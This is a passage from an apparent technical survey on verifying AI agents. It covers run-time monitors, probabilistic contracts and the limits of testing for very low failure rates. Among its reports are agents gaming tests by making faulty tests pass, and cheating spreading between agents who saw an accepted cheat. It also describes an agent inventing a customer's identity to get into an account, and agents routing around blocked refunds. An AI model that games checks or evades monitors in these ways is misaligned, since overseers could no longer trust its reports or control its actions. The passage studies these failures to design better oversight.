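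The results for code were weaker. Summed across categories, the paper's figures show that the agent tried to run 422 programs in response to 750 risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). A person then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless. The published success rate of over 90% is consistent with leaving out two categories whose programs, on inspection, did not contain the requested fault. In the category for side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. A rule can be complete for a payment tool, which does one thing, but not for a tool that runs any program, because nobody can list all the ways it could cause harm. Wang and colleagues also wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so these results are weak evidence of how well such rules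 would catch hazards that nobody had described in advance.

Agent-C is designed for rules about the order of events. One of its test rules, which closely resembles the refund rule, lets the agent look up an order only after an identity lookup has returned the customer who owns that order. Agent-C translates the rule and the log into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checks whether the run could still comply after the proposed call. Agent-C discards the call unless the solver finds that it could.

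With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and have the model generate a different one. With a model behind a vendor's interface, it has to send the whole prompt again. After a limited number of attempts, it gives the model an error message. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. The table shows the share of runs that followed the rules without a monitor, and the share of tasks that agents completed while following them.

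| Model | Tasks | Followed the rules, no monitor | Completed within the rules, no monitor | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Retail | 23% | 11% | 42% |
| | Airline | 35% | 12% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| | Airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| | Airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |

With the Agent-C monitor, every run followed the rules. Enforcement helped the small model most, and the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks was about as large as the reported margin of error. The monitor made a bigger difference for Claude when the simulated customer was trying to get something forbidden. In 17 such retail scenarios, Claude did what the customer wanted 29% of the time without the monitor and never with it. The monitor made tasks take 44% longer on average, as measured with Qwen3-32B.

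The score of 100% shows that the software works as designed, but not that the formal rules capture everything in the written policy. For example, τ-bench requires an agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before some actions. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records this confirmation in the log. A log can therefore comply even if the customer never gave the confirmation that the agent recorded. The company in the refund example avoids this problem by accepting only a result from the identity tool. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, so a company whose agents share accounts would need to lock an account between the check and the payment.

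*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tries to prove the monitor's code correct before using it. A language model turns a written safety request into a Python function and a set of formal conditions the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and then uses a program verifier to prove that the function meets the conditions. At run time, the function decides whether each proposed action may go ahead.

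The proof doesn't cover the information that the function receives. In the experiments, a language model read the agent's data and filled in the function's arguments. If that model reads "thank you, that matches" in the refund conversation and records the identity check as successful, a correct function will approve the payment. In one test, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden web actions. A monitor that depends on a model's reading of a conversation has a failure rate, which the company has to measure.

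Miculicich and colleagues also compared what happens after the monitor detects a violation. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and averaged the results over four kinds of attack.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
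| Ask for a new plan and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

The agent completed about 62% of tasks when nobody attacked it, so the last method did not reduce task completion. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40% of tasks. This test therefore supports VeriGuard's way of intervening more than the proof.

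Even a monitor whose code has been fully proved correct can enforce only the rules somebody has written. In a small file-system test, Koomullil used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify each decision. The monitor blocked 67% of the unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The other 33% got through because the rules lacked clauses covering them.

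### Whether the agent can still finish the task

A monitor is of little use to the company if it stops customers with valid claims from getting their money. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the best-known evidence against run-time enforcement, reports that a verifier intercepted 94% of an agent's rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules.

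The experiment used 2,970 simulated conversations on τ-bench and two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the monitored version, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and then, with different instructions, acted as the verifier. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could try again. An audit program later searched the logs for changes made before an identity check, irreversible transactions without the customer's confirmation, and identifiers the agent had invented.

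| Model | Tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed within the rules, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed within the rules, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| | Retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| | Retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Without a verifier, agents completed almost nothing within the rules, and adding one slightly improved three of the four results, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that blocking prevents safe completion. Across all conversations with a verifier, agents succeeded 18.7% of the time when the only problem was a rejection and 21.3% of the time when there was no problem. The clearer drawback was extra computation, as the verifier roughly doubled the number of model calls and increased the number of tokens by a factor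 of 2.0 to 2.8.

The 94% figure comes from only one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. For the same model and tasks, the audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of conversations. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the verifier and the audit counted different things as violations. The verifier's printed instructions, which told it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, suggest that they did. In one conversation, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details, and the agent got into an account.

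The refund rule has a gap, because a monitor that tests only whether the identity check succeeded would have allowed a refund to the account in that example. Sah and colleagues propose using a program to check that every identifier in a tool call appeared earlier in the conversation's records. The refund agent's rule should require that the details used in the identity check came from the customer.

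The verifier also could not enforce an absolute rule, because it was a language model and because the system carried out the agent's last proposal after three rejections in one turn. The system did this in only 28 conversations, and ending them instead would have changed the results very little, but a "shall never" requirement cannot include such an exception.

Dantas and colleagues call the result the most consequential in their survey, but warn that it comes from a single study and needs independent replication. The Agent-C experiments used different models and a different definition of a violation, so they are not a replication. They do show that low completion is not inevitable on τ-bench, even for small models. Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either model Sah and colleagues tested, completed about 40% of tasks within Agent-C's rules.

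An agent may also respond to a block by finding another route. If the monitor blocks a refund, the refund agent might issue a gift card or send a free replacement. A rule against giving value to unverified customers therefore has to cover every tool that can do so.

### Requirements with no action to block

Defenders of run-time enforcement reply that simple checks by ordinary programs can do much more than companies now use them for. Hong and colleagues analysed the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks covering customer service, in-car assistants and medical records. They concluded that ordinary programs could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of a tool call. When the rules appeared only in the model's instructions, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcement eliminated a large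 class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call gives the agent clear feedback, so it can try a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong result.

They distinguish these checks from monitors that use a language model as a judge, which can make violations rarer but cannot guarantee that none will occur. A better agent can also reduce violations without ruling them out. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. The verifier that Sah and colleagues tested was itself a language model, so their results are weak evidence against checks by ordinary programs.

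The 74% figure applies to agents with a fixed set of tools for a particular business. It would probably be lower for a general-purpose assistant that can run any command, for the same reason that AgentSpec had trouble with code. Even in a well-defined business, some requirements concern what the agent says. A program can intercept a message before the customer sees it, but judging whether the message is courteous, honest or good advice requires one of the fallible checkers described earlier, so these requirements still need a threshold.

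Engineers can sometimes enforce a rule about an agent's text by checking its tool calls instead. For example, the monitor can enforce "The agent shall not reveal order details to an unverified customer" by blocking the order lookup until the customer has passed an identity check, so that the agent has no details to reveal. This doesn't work for advice about whether to return a kettle or have it repaired, because the agent needs the same information to give good advice as to give bad advice.

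Honesty is a particular problem after the monitor blocks a payment, because the agent may still tell the customer that the money is on its way. The company could send all confirmations from the payment system and tell customers to rely only on those. The agent's statement would still be false, and the company would have to sample conversations to find out how often the agent makes such statements.

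## The case for probabilistic contracts over steps and components

Sampling, calculation and run-time enforcement each work well for some stages of a long task, but none covers every stage. Advocates of probabilistic contracts would check each stage with whichever method suits it, attach a probability to each stage's guarantee, and combine the guarantees into one for the whole task.

### How the probabilities combine

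Small failure rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.999 completes 1,000 independent steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, it could fail on only about one step in 100,000.

The refund company could divide its agent into three components and write a contract for each. The probabilities here are illustrative.

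| Component | Assumes | Guarantees | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The message concerns one order | It passes on the account that the customer named | 0.99 |
| Identity check | The account is the one that the customer named | It reports success only for the account's owner | 0.99 |
| Payment | The reported check is genuine | It pays the right amount to the checked account | 0.99 |

Each guarantee supplies what the next component assumes. The chain rule of probability then gives the chance that all three hold:

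```
P(all three) = P(reader) × P(identity, given reader)
                         × P(payment, given reader and identity)
```

The formula is exact no matter how the components' failures are related, but its second and third factors are conditional probabilities. The identity check's probability therefore has to be measured on account numbers that the reader passed on correctly in real conversations. A supplier who tests the check on neatly typed account numbers measures a different probability.

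If the company knows only how often each component fails overall, it can add the failure rates. Three components that each fail on 1% of requests can cause at most 3% of requests to fail, so at least 97% succeed. This bound holds however the failures depend on one another. The success rate is lowest when no two components fail on the same request and highest when all three always fail together.

| Parts | Success rate of each | All succeed, worst case | If independent | If failures always coincide |
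|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 97% | 97.03% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0% | 37% | 99.9% |

Assuming independence makes almost no difference to the estimated overall success rate of three reliable components, but over a thousand steps with the same success rate per step, the overall rate could be almost anything, depending on how failures are correlated.

When every part of a chain must work, failures that coincide make the chain fail less often than independent failures would. They have the opposite effect when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Two checks that each miss 1% of forged identities will both miss the same forgery once in 10,000 attempts if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if they always miss the same ones.

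Testing an agent's components separately takes more runs than testing the whole agent. For a 1% limit on failed requests at 95% confidence, the company needs 299 runs of the whole agent without a failure. To get the same assurance from the three components without assuming independence, it could allow each component a failure rate of a third of 1%, and each test a third of the 5% chance of wrongly accepting. Each component would then need 1,227 runs without a failure, or 3,681 in all. Contracts are worth the extra runs if a component costs much less to run than the whole agent, if engineers can prove one of the components correct, or if the company wants to replace one component without retesting the others.

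### ProbGuard

One alternative to assuming that steps are independent is to measure how each step depends on the agent's situation. *ProbGuard* (originally Pro2Guard), from the group that developed AgentSpec, learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to predict violations.

An engineer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is an abstract state. A program converts the recorded runs into sequences of these states and counts how often each state follows another. It then adds one to the count of every move between states the engineer considers possible, so that a possible move that never occurred in the recordings still gets a small probability.

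A version for the refund agent might have three states. In `waiting`, nobody has checked the customer's identity. In `checked`, the check has succeeded, and in `unsafe`, the agent has paid without one. The last two are final as far as this rule is concerned. Suppose that in 30 recorded runs the agent takes 300 steps from `waiting`, of which 270 leave it there, 24 lead to `checked` and 6 lead to `unsafe`. Before the program adds one to each count, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Let x be the probability that an agent in `waiting` ever reaches `unsafe`. It either gets there on the next step or stays in `waiting` and faces the same risk again:

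```
x = 0.02 + 0.90x
x = 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20
```

A 2% risk per step has become a 20% risk per run. With the adjusted counts, the risk per run is 7/32, or about 22%, so the predicted probability of staying safe is 0.78.

ProbGuard intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. At θ = 0.9, it would intervene at the start of every refund conversation. At θ = 0.7, it would never intervene in time, because the predicted probability stays at 0.78 until the agent has paid. To tell risky conversations from ordinary ones, the engineer would have to add facts to the state, such as whether the customer has refused the check.

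The researchers tested ProbGuard on household tasks in a simulator, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the task or added a warning to the agent's prompt, with the rule at risk and the evidence for the prediction.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
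| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. The warning preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but one run in seven was still unsafe because the agent could ignore the warning.

A second experiment used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. At θ = 0.7, ProbGuard warned of a violation up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its longest warning was 15.84 seconds. However, in three of the seven scenarios, the warning at this threshold came less than a second before the violation, which is probably too late to avoid a collision.

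ProbGuard has a formal guarantee that the predicted probability is close to the true one, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. The researchers learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that getting within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would have required between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, and at least 530 for household tasks. Even a 10-point margin is far too wide for a 1% requirement. In the refund example, six failures in 30 runs are compatible with a true risk of about 8% to 39%.

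Driving is especially hard to model this way because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps, so the prediction depends on very small probabilities of leaving that state. If the refund agent's chances of moving to `checked` and `unsafe` were 0.0008 and 0.0002 per step, overestimating the second by 0.0002 would raise the predicted risk from 20% to 33%.

Recording more runs would not fix a badly chosen set of states. If an agent becomes more likely to skip the check each time a customer complains, and the state doesn't record complaints, the prediction will be too low for customers who complain repeatedly. ProbGuard's guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error.

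### Bounds that hold under any correlation

A monitor may also have to combine several uncertain facts about the current run. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, published in June 2026 by a team led by Google DeepMind, describes how to calculate an upper limit on the chance that an action violates a policy, however those facts are correlated.

In one of its examples, a policy forbids an agent to send confidential information about a company to an outside service. The agent is about to make a call that draws on two messages from the user. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of concerning the company and the other 0.25. A monitor that compares each probability with a cutoff of 0.5 treats both messages as harmless and allows the call. But the probability that at least one of them concerns the company is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or 0.59, if the two are independent,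 and reaches its maximum of 0.70 if at most one of them can. The framework compares 0.70 with the cutoff and blocks the call.

To follow such risks through a series of actions, the monitor needs a rule for each tool. A copied file is as sensitive as the original, and a merged file is sensitive if either source was. A redacted file is sensitive only if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed. Suppose an agent redacts a file that is sensitive with probability 0.9, using a tool that fails 10% of the time. It then merges the result with a file that is sensitive with probability 0.2 and sends the merged file to a supplier. If the sensitivity of each original file and the tool's failure are all independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. The worst case is 30%, which occurs if the tool fails only on sensitive files and the second file is sensitive only when the redacted file is not.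 A company that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would allow this transfer if its monitor assumed independence.

The difference can be much larger for repeated safeguards, as with the two identity checks. If a redaction tool fails 10% of the time and the agent runs it twice, the combined failure rate may still be close to 10%, rather than the 1% expected if the failures were independent.

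Calculating the worst case exactly requires considering every combination of facts, and 20 facts have more than a million combinations. The framework therefore solves an easier problem that tracks only single facts and pairs. The result can be higher than the true worst case but never lower, so the monitor may block too much but won't underestimate the risk. The calculation took less than a third of a second on average for the agent tasks tested.

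On those tasks, the framework caught every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked did exceed it. A sampling method that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the risky actions on command-line tasks. The independence assumption explains only part of that gap, because the sampler also drew each probability from anywhere in the range the classifiers gave. When it used the top of each range instead, it missed only 4% to 17%.

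The team also generated the classifiers' probabilities at random and defined a violation as an action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. The experiment therefore shows that the shortcut closely approximates the full calculation, but it doesn't measure how many real leaks the shortcut would prevent.

The guarantee depends on the error rates of the classifiers and tools, which an engineer has to measure on representative data. It also assumes that attackers cannot change those rates, for example by wording a confidential message so that the classifier overlooks it. In long runs, the upper limit on risk can reach 1 even when every individual risk is small. If an agent merges 20 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the individual risks are independent. A monitor that uses this limit would block the merged file whatever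 cutoff the company chose.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the probability into a contract that the company writes before it deploys the agent. The contract lists what must be true at the start, which rules apply to the agent's state and actions, and what to do after a violation. Some rules are hard, such as never revealing personal data. The agent may briefly break soft rules, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers.

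An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) over a session of fixed length if it meets two conditions. With probability at least p, it follows every hard rule at every step. Also with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it is following falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps. In PCTL, these become

```
P≥p [G (hard_share = 1)]
P≥p [G (soft_share < 1 − δ → F≤k soft_share ≥ 1 − δ)]
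```

With ten soft rules, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft rule at any time, and if it breaks two or more, it has three steps to recover. The definition allows the agent to break the same soft rule throughout the session, so a company that cares about a particular soft rule should give that rule its own requirement.

The number δ is a tolerance for deviation. Bensalem and colleagues misreport it as a confidence parameter in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, where a contract holds "with confidence 1 − δ". A buyer who followed that description would think δ = 0.1 meant a test with 90% confidence, when it lets the agent ignore one soft rule in ten. The definition contains no confidence level, so the parties must agree on one separately.

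Recovery can make a large difference over a long session. If an agent follows the soft rules with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, it completes 100 steps without a breach 37% of the time. If it also repairs 95% of breaches in time, at most 5% of 100-step sessions (100 × 0.01 × 0.05) contain an unrepaired breach. Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but only the bound is linear. With independent steps, the probability of having no unrepaired breach still falls exponentially, to 95% after 100 steps and 37% after 2,000. Recovery doesn't help with a safety property such as the refund rule.

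For a chain of agents that pass work to one another, Bhardwaj multiplies the probabilities. If five agents each satisfy their contracts 95% of the time, and the four handovers between them each work 98% of the time, the chain is at least 71% reliable. This assumes that once an agent receives a valid input, its chance of success doesn't depend on how the previous agent produced it. Without any assumption about dependence, the lower limit is 67%.

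Bensalem and colleagues argue that multiplying the agents' success probabilities gives too pessimistic an estimate when agents share failures. They are right about a chain in which every agent must succeed, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs. Bhardwaj warns that multiplying is too optimistic if the agents share a language model, because they may fail together. That warning applies if one agent reviews another's work.

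The evidence for the framework is weak. Bhardwaj built the benchmark, a set of 200 synthetic records with the violations already marked. The accompanying software found every violation, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that this shows only that the software matches the definitions.

Bhardwaj also tested seven language models as financial advisers, in 420 conversations of six turns each. Half the conversations included the contract's rules in the prompt, a monitor, and a second attempt after a soft violation. The main result is that agents with contracts "detect" 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts miss. However, Bhardwaj later ran the conversations without contracts through the same evaluator, which found at most 0.3 violations per session. On these figures, agents with contracts broke far more soft rules. Either the contract made their behaviour worse or the evaluator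 treated the two groups differently. Bhardwaj interprets the result as greater transparency, but that could explain the difference only if the conversations without contracts had not been checked for violations.

The scores for hard rules don't estimate p either, because they give the average share of the rules that an agent followed, and p is the probability that it followed all of them throughout a session. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% with a contract, yet it averaged 1.93 hard violations per session. To demonstrate p, a supplier has to count the sessions without any hard violation.

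### Three layers of contracts

Bensalem and colleagues (May 2026) argue that a safe agent needs at least three separately certified layers, because the information needed to judge its safety becomes available at different times. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms before 15:00 without disturbing anyone's rest.

The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions, policies and ethical rules before the robot has observed anything. It would reject a plan that sends the robot into a room during rest hours. The operational layer uses current conditions to decide whether the robot may act, and with how much freedom. If staff have closed a room for a medical procedure, it blocks the visit. The functional layer monitors the robot's movements as they happen and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. For the refund agent, the equivalents might be a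 check of its plan, a check that the identity service is working, and a monitor on each payment.

This argument shows that one check at one moment isn't enough. It is less convincing as an argument for exactly three layers, because a single monitor that runs before every tool call also receives new information as the task proceeds. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a monitor contains the three stages implicitly, which makes the claim partly a matter of definition. Their stronger point is the practical one that separate stages let engineers measure and audit each one's failure rate and see which layer to improve.

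To combine the layers, they use the chain rule when the conditional probabilities are known and the bound that holds under any dependence when they are not. They also offer an intermediate formula for a company that knows how often each pair of layers fails together. This formula adds the three pairwise probabilities to that bound. As printed, it is wrong because it overcounts runs in which all three layers fail. If each layer fails 1% of the time and all three always fail together, the formula gives 0.97 + 0.03, or 100% safety, for a system that fails in 1% of runs. Adding only two of the three pairwise probabilities always gives a valid lower bound on safety, which in this case is 99%.

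The proposal is a position paper with illustrative numbers, and Bensalem and colleagues list several problems that engineers would have to solve before using it. The first is estimating the probabilities, where they argue that the standard methods don't apply, partly because the same instruction can produce different plans. But random output doesn't by itself make whole runs dependent on each other. The difficulty is that each step within a run depends on the text before it, so a tester can't count a thousand steps from one conversation as a thousand independent trials.

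Uncertainty also accumulates when a company combines estimates. Three limits that each hold at 95% confidence are certain to hold together only at 85%.

Another open problem is what a component should guarantee when its input slightly violates the contract's assumption. In the usual theory, it guarantees nothing. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts in which a small violation weakens the guarantee only slightly. This requires a way to measure how far an input is from the permitted ones. Engineers can do that for speeds and distances, but nobody has a comparable measure for the meaning of a customer's message.

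Finally, the three layers cover only a single agent. When several agents work together, one can mislead another without giving it an obviously harmful instruction. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised person.

### Whether agents fail independently

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how one agent's failure affects others. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

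In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone doesn't prove that cheating spreads, because agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

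Other experiments isolated the effect by changing only what agents could see of their teammates' work. When the shared record contained one cheat marked as accepted instead of none, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

These results are a problem even for bounds that allow any dependence, because no formula for combining failure rates can correct for rates measured under the wrong conditions. When the Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. For a team of four, the bound would limit the share of teams with at least one cheat to 28%. That is correct if each agent still cheats 7% of the time in the team, but the rate changes once agents see one another's work. On the first network problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents gave no warnings.

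A reliable reviewer doesn't fully solve this. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, although nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected". A contract that guarantees only the reviewer's accuracy does not cover what the next agent can read. Vaid suggests removing rejected work from the record but did not test this.

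Cheating seems to carry over less when a new agent takes over. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. A company can therefore make the stages of a task closer to independent by using a new agent for each and passing on as little text as possible.

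The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages can't be applied to refunds. But a company whose agents share notes should measure each agent's failure rate when it can see realistic notes, including some that describe a refund paid without an identity check.

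## The case that very low failure rates cannot be verified by testing

The test plans in earlier sections were for failure limits of 1% or 0.1%. Suppose the refund company instead wants at most one unverified refund in a billion requests. Under the zero-failure rule, it would need about 3 billion runs without a failure. If it can afford only 10,000, an agent that fails once in a million requests, a thousand times the limit, has a 99% chance of passing them all. Sceptics argue that a requirement is not verifiable if no feasible test could refute it, however precise its number. IEEE's definition supports them, since it requires a finite, cost-effective verification process.

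### Ten billion hours of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, used a short calculation to argue that testing cannot verify very low failure rates. Their example is a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 / 10⁻⁹, or 10 billion, hours before it fails, which is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

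The 114 years is only the expected wait for one failure, and a conclusion based on one failure is often wrong. Showing compliance at 95% confidence would require running the 10,000 copies for about 342 years without a failure.

Some engineers hoped to avoid this by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. Butler and Finelli tried it on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures predicts that the program will be good enough after 23 repairs. Even if the line is right, the method fails because failures would by then be so rare that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

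Redundancy can lower the predicted failure rate, but the prediction often assumes that failures are independent, which testing cannot confirm. For example, three teams can write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

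### Limits that move

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after surveying more kinds of evidence. They showed the limits of the reliability claims that testing, extrapolation from repairs, redundancy and good engineering practice can each support. Combining them helped, but the reliability that could be shown often still fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. A buyer could then accept the system with limited confidence, reject it, or loosen the requirement and openly defend that as a decision about acceptable risk.

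Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit on the failure rate that anyone can demonstrate. Later writers often credit them with one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the confidence that the buyer wants, and it shifts as technology improves. By 2011, fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the weak point had become the equipment that runs the test and the checker that judges it. Requirements had also tightened, from a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to 10⁻⁹ for that of a proposed new British reactor.

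### What aviation does instead

Aviation sets numerical limits on dangerous failures of hardware but not of software. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that hardware receives a quantitative safety objective, an upper limit on how often it may contribute to an accident or other harmful event, while software receives a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously its developers must look for mistakes. Because software doesn't wear out, its failures come from design errors, and the rules focus on removing them.

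In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor quote a standard that its wording suggests is DO-178C. The standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation was demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. Some of their readers saw the same argument as a defence of the standard, since regulators would be right not to ask for a number that nobody can demonstrate.

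Machine learning fits this arrangement poorly, because a network can be developed exactly as the specified process requires and still misread a new image. Pai expects regulators to require numerical objectives for learned components. In Pai's example, a camera and a neural network warn the crew of a taxiing aircraft about "No Entry" signs. The pilots are already watching for the signs, so a missed warning counts as minor, and the component may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images and raises the alarm if it finds the sign in at least 6. If images fail independently, a detector that misses the sign in 10% of images will fail to raise the alarm about once in 20,000 operations, which is well within the objective.

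As in the lane-keeping case, successive images do not fail independently. Pai acknowledges this and allows the calculation for setting requirements but not for verifying them. However, the dependence between images affects the requirements too. A detector that misses every image of one sign in ten also has a 10% miss rate per image, yet it misses signs 500 times as often as the objective allows. The limit per image therefore cannot replace the limit per taxi operation, which Pai also lists. Verifying the limit per operation directly with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent operations without a missed sign. That test is large but feasible, because the objective for a minor failure is much looser than one in a billion.

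### Slow systems tested quickly

Butler and Finelli also described an exception to their own argument. The time needed depends on how many inputs a system handles during a mission and how quickly a tester can run each one. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, their one-in-a-billion limit for ten hours requires these expected times to the first failure:

| Inputs in normal use | Expected test time |
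|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They saw little use for the exception. A flight-control computer takes at least ten inputs per second, slower systems usually need longer for each input, and somebody has to check every answer.

Language-model agents come much closer to meeting the condition. The refund agent handles a thousand requests a day, each as a separate run. If the company will tolerate one unverified refund in ten years, the limit is one in 3.65 million requests. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit takes about 11 million runs without an unverified refund, or 30 years of normal business. At the speed assumed earlier, about 73 seconds per conversation, one machine would need 25 years to complete the test, and a thousand machines would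 need nine days. Copies of an agent cost nothing to build, unlike copies of a flight computer. At an illustrative ten cents per conversation, the test would cost $1.1 million.

At the same price, testing to a limit of one in a billion would cost $300 million. Long tasks are also a problem, because 11 million runs of a five-hour agent task take more than 6,000 machine-years. The count of runs starts again whenever the vendor replaces the model.

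Running more simulated conversations does not make the simulated customers more realistic. If one real conversation in 100,000 contains something that simulated customers never do, the agent might fail every time it happens. No number of simulated runs can then support a limit below one in 100,000 for real customers. Parallel simulation therefore weakens the argument that testing would take too long, but it does not resolve Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about the test itself. Those doubts become more serious as the permitted failure rate falls.

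### Counting evidence from before the test

A supplier usually knows something about a system before testing starts, and Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results. The assessor writes down a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the results. This gives a probability that this particular system complies, which the confidence levels in earlier sections do not provide.

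Few assessors can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

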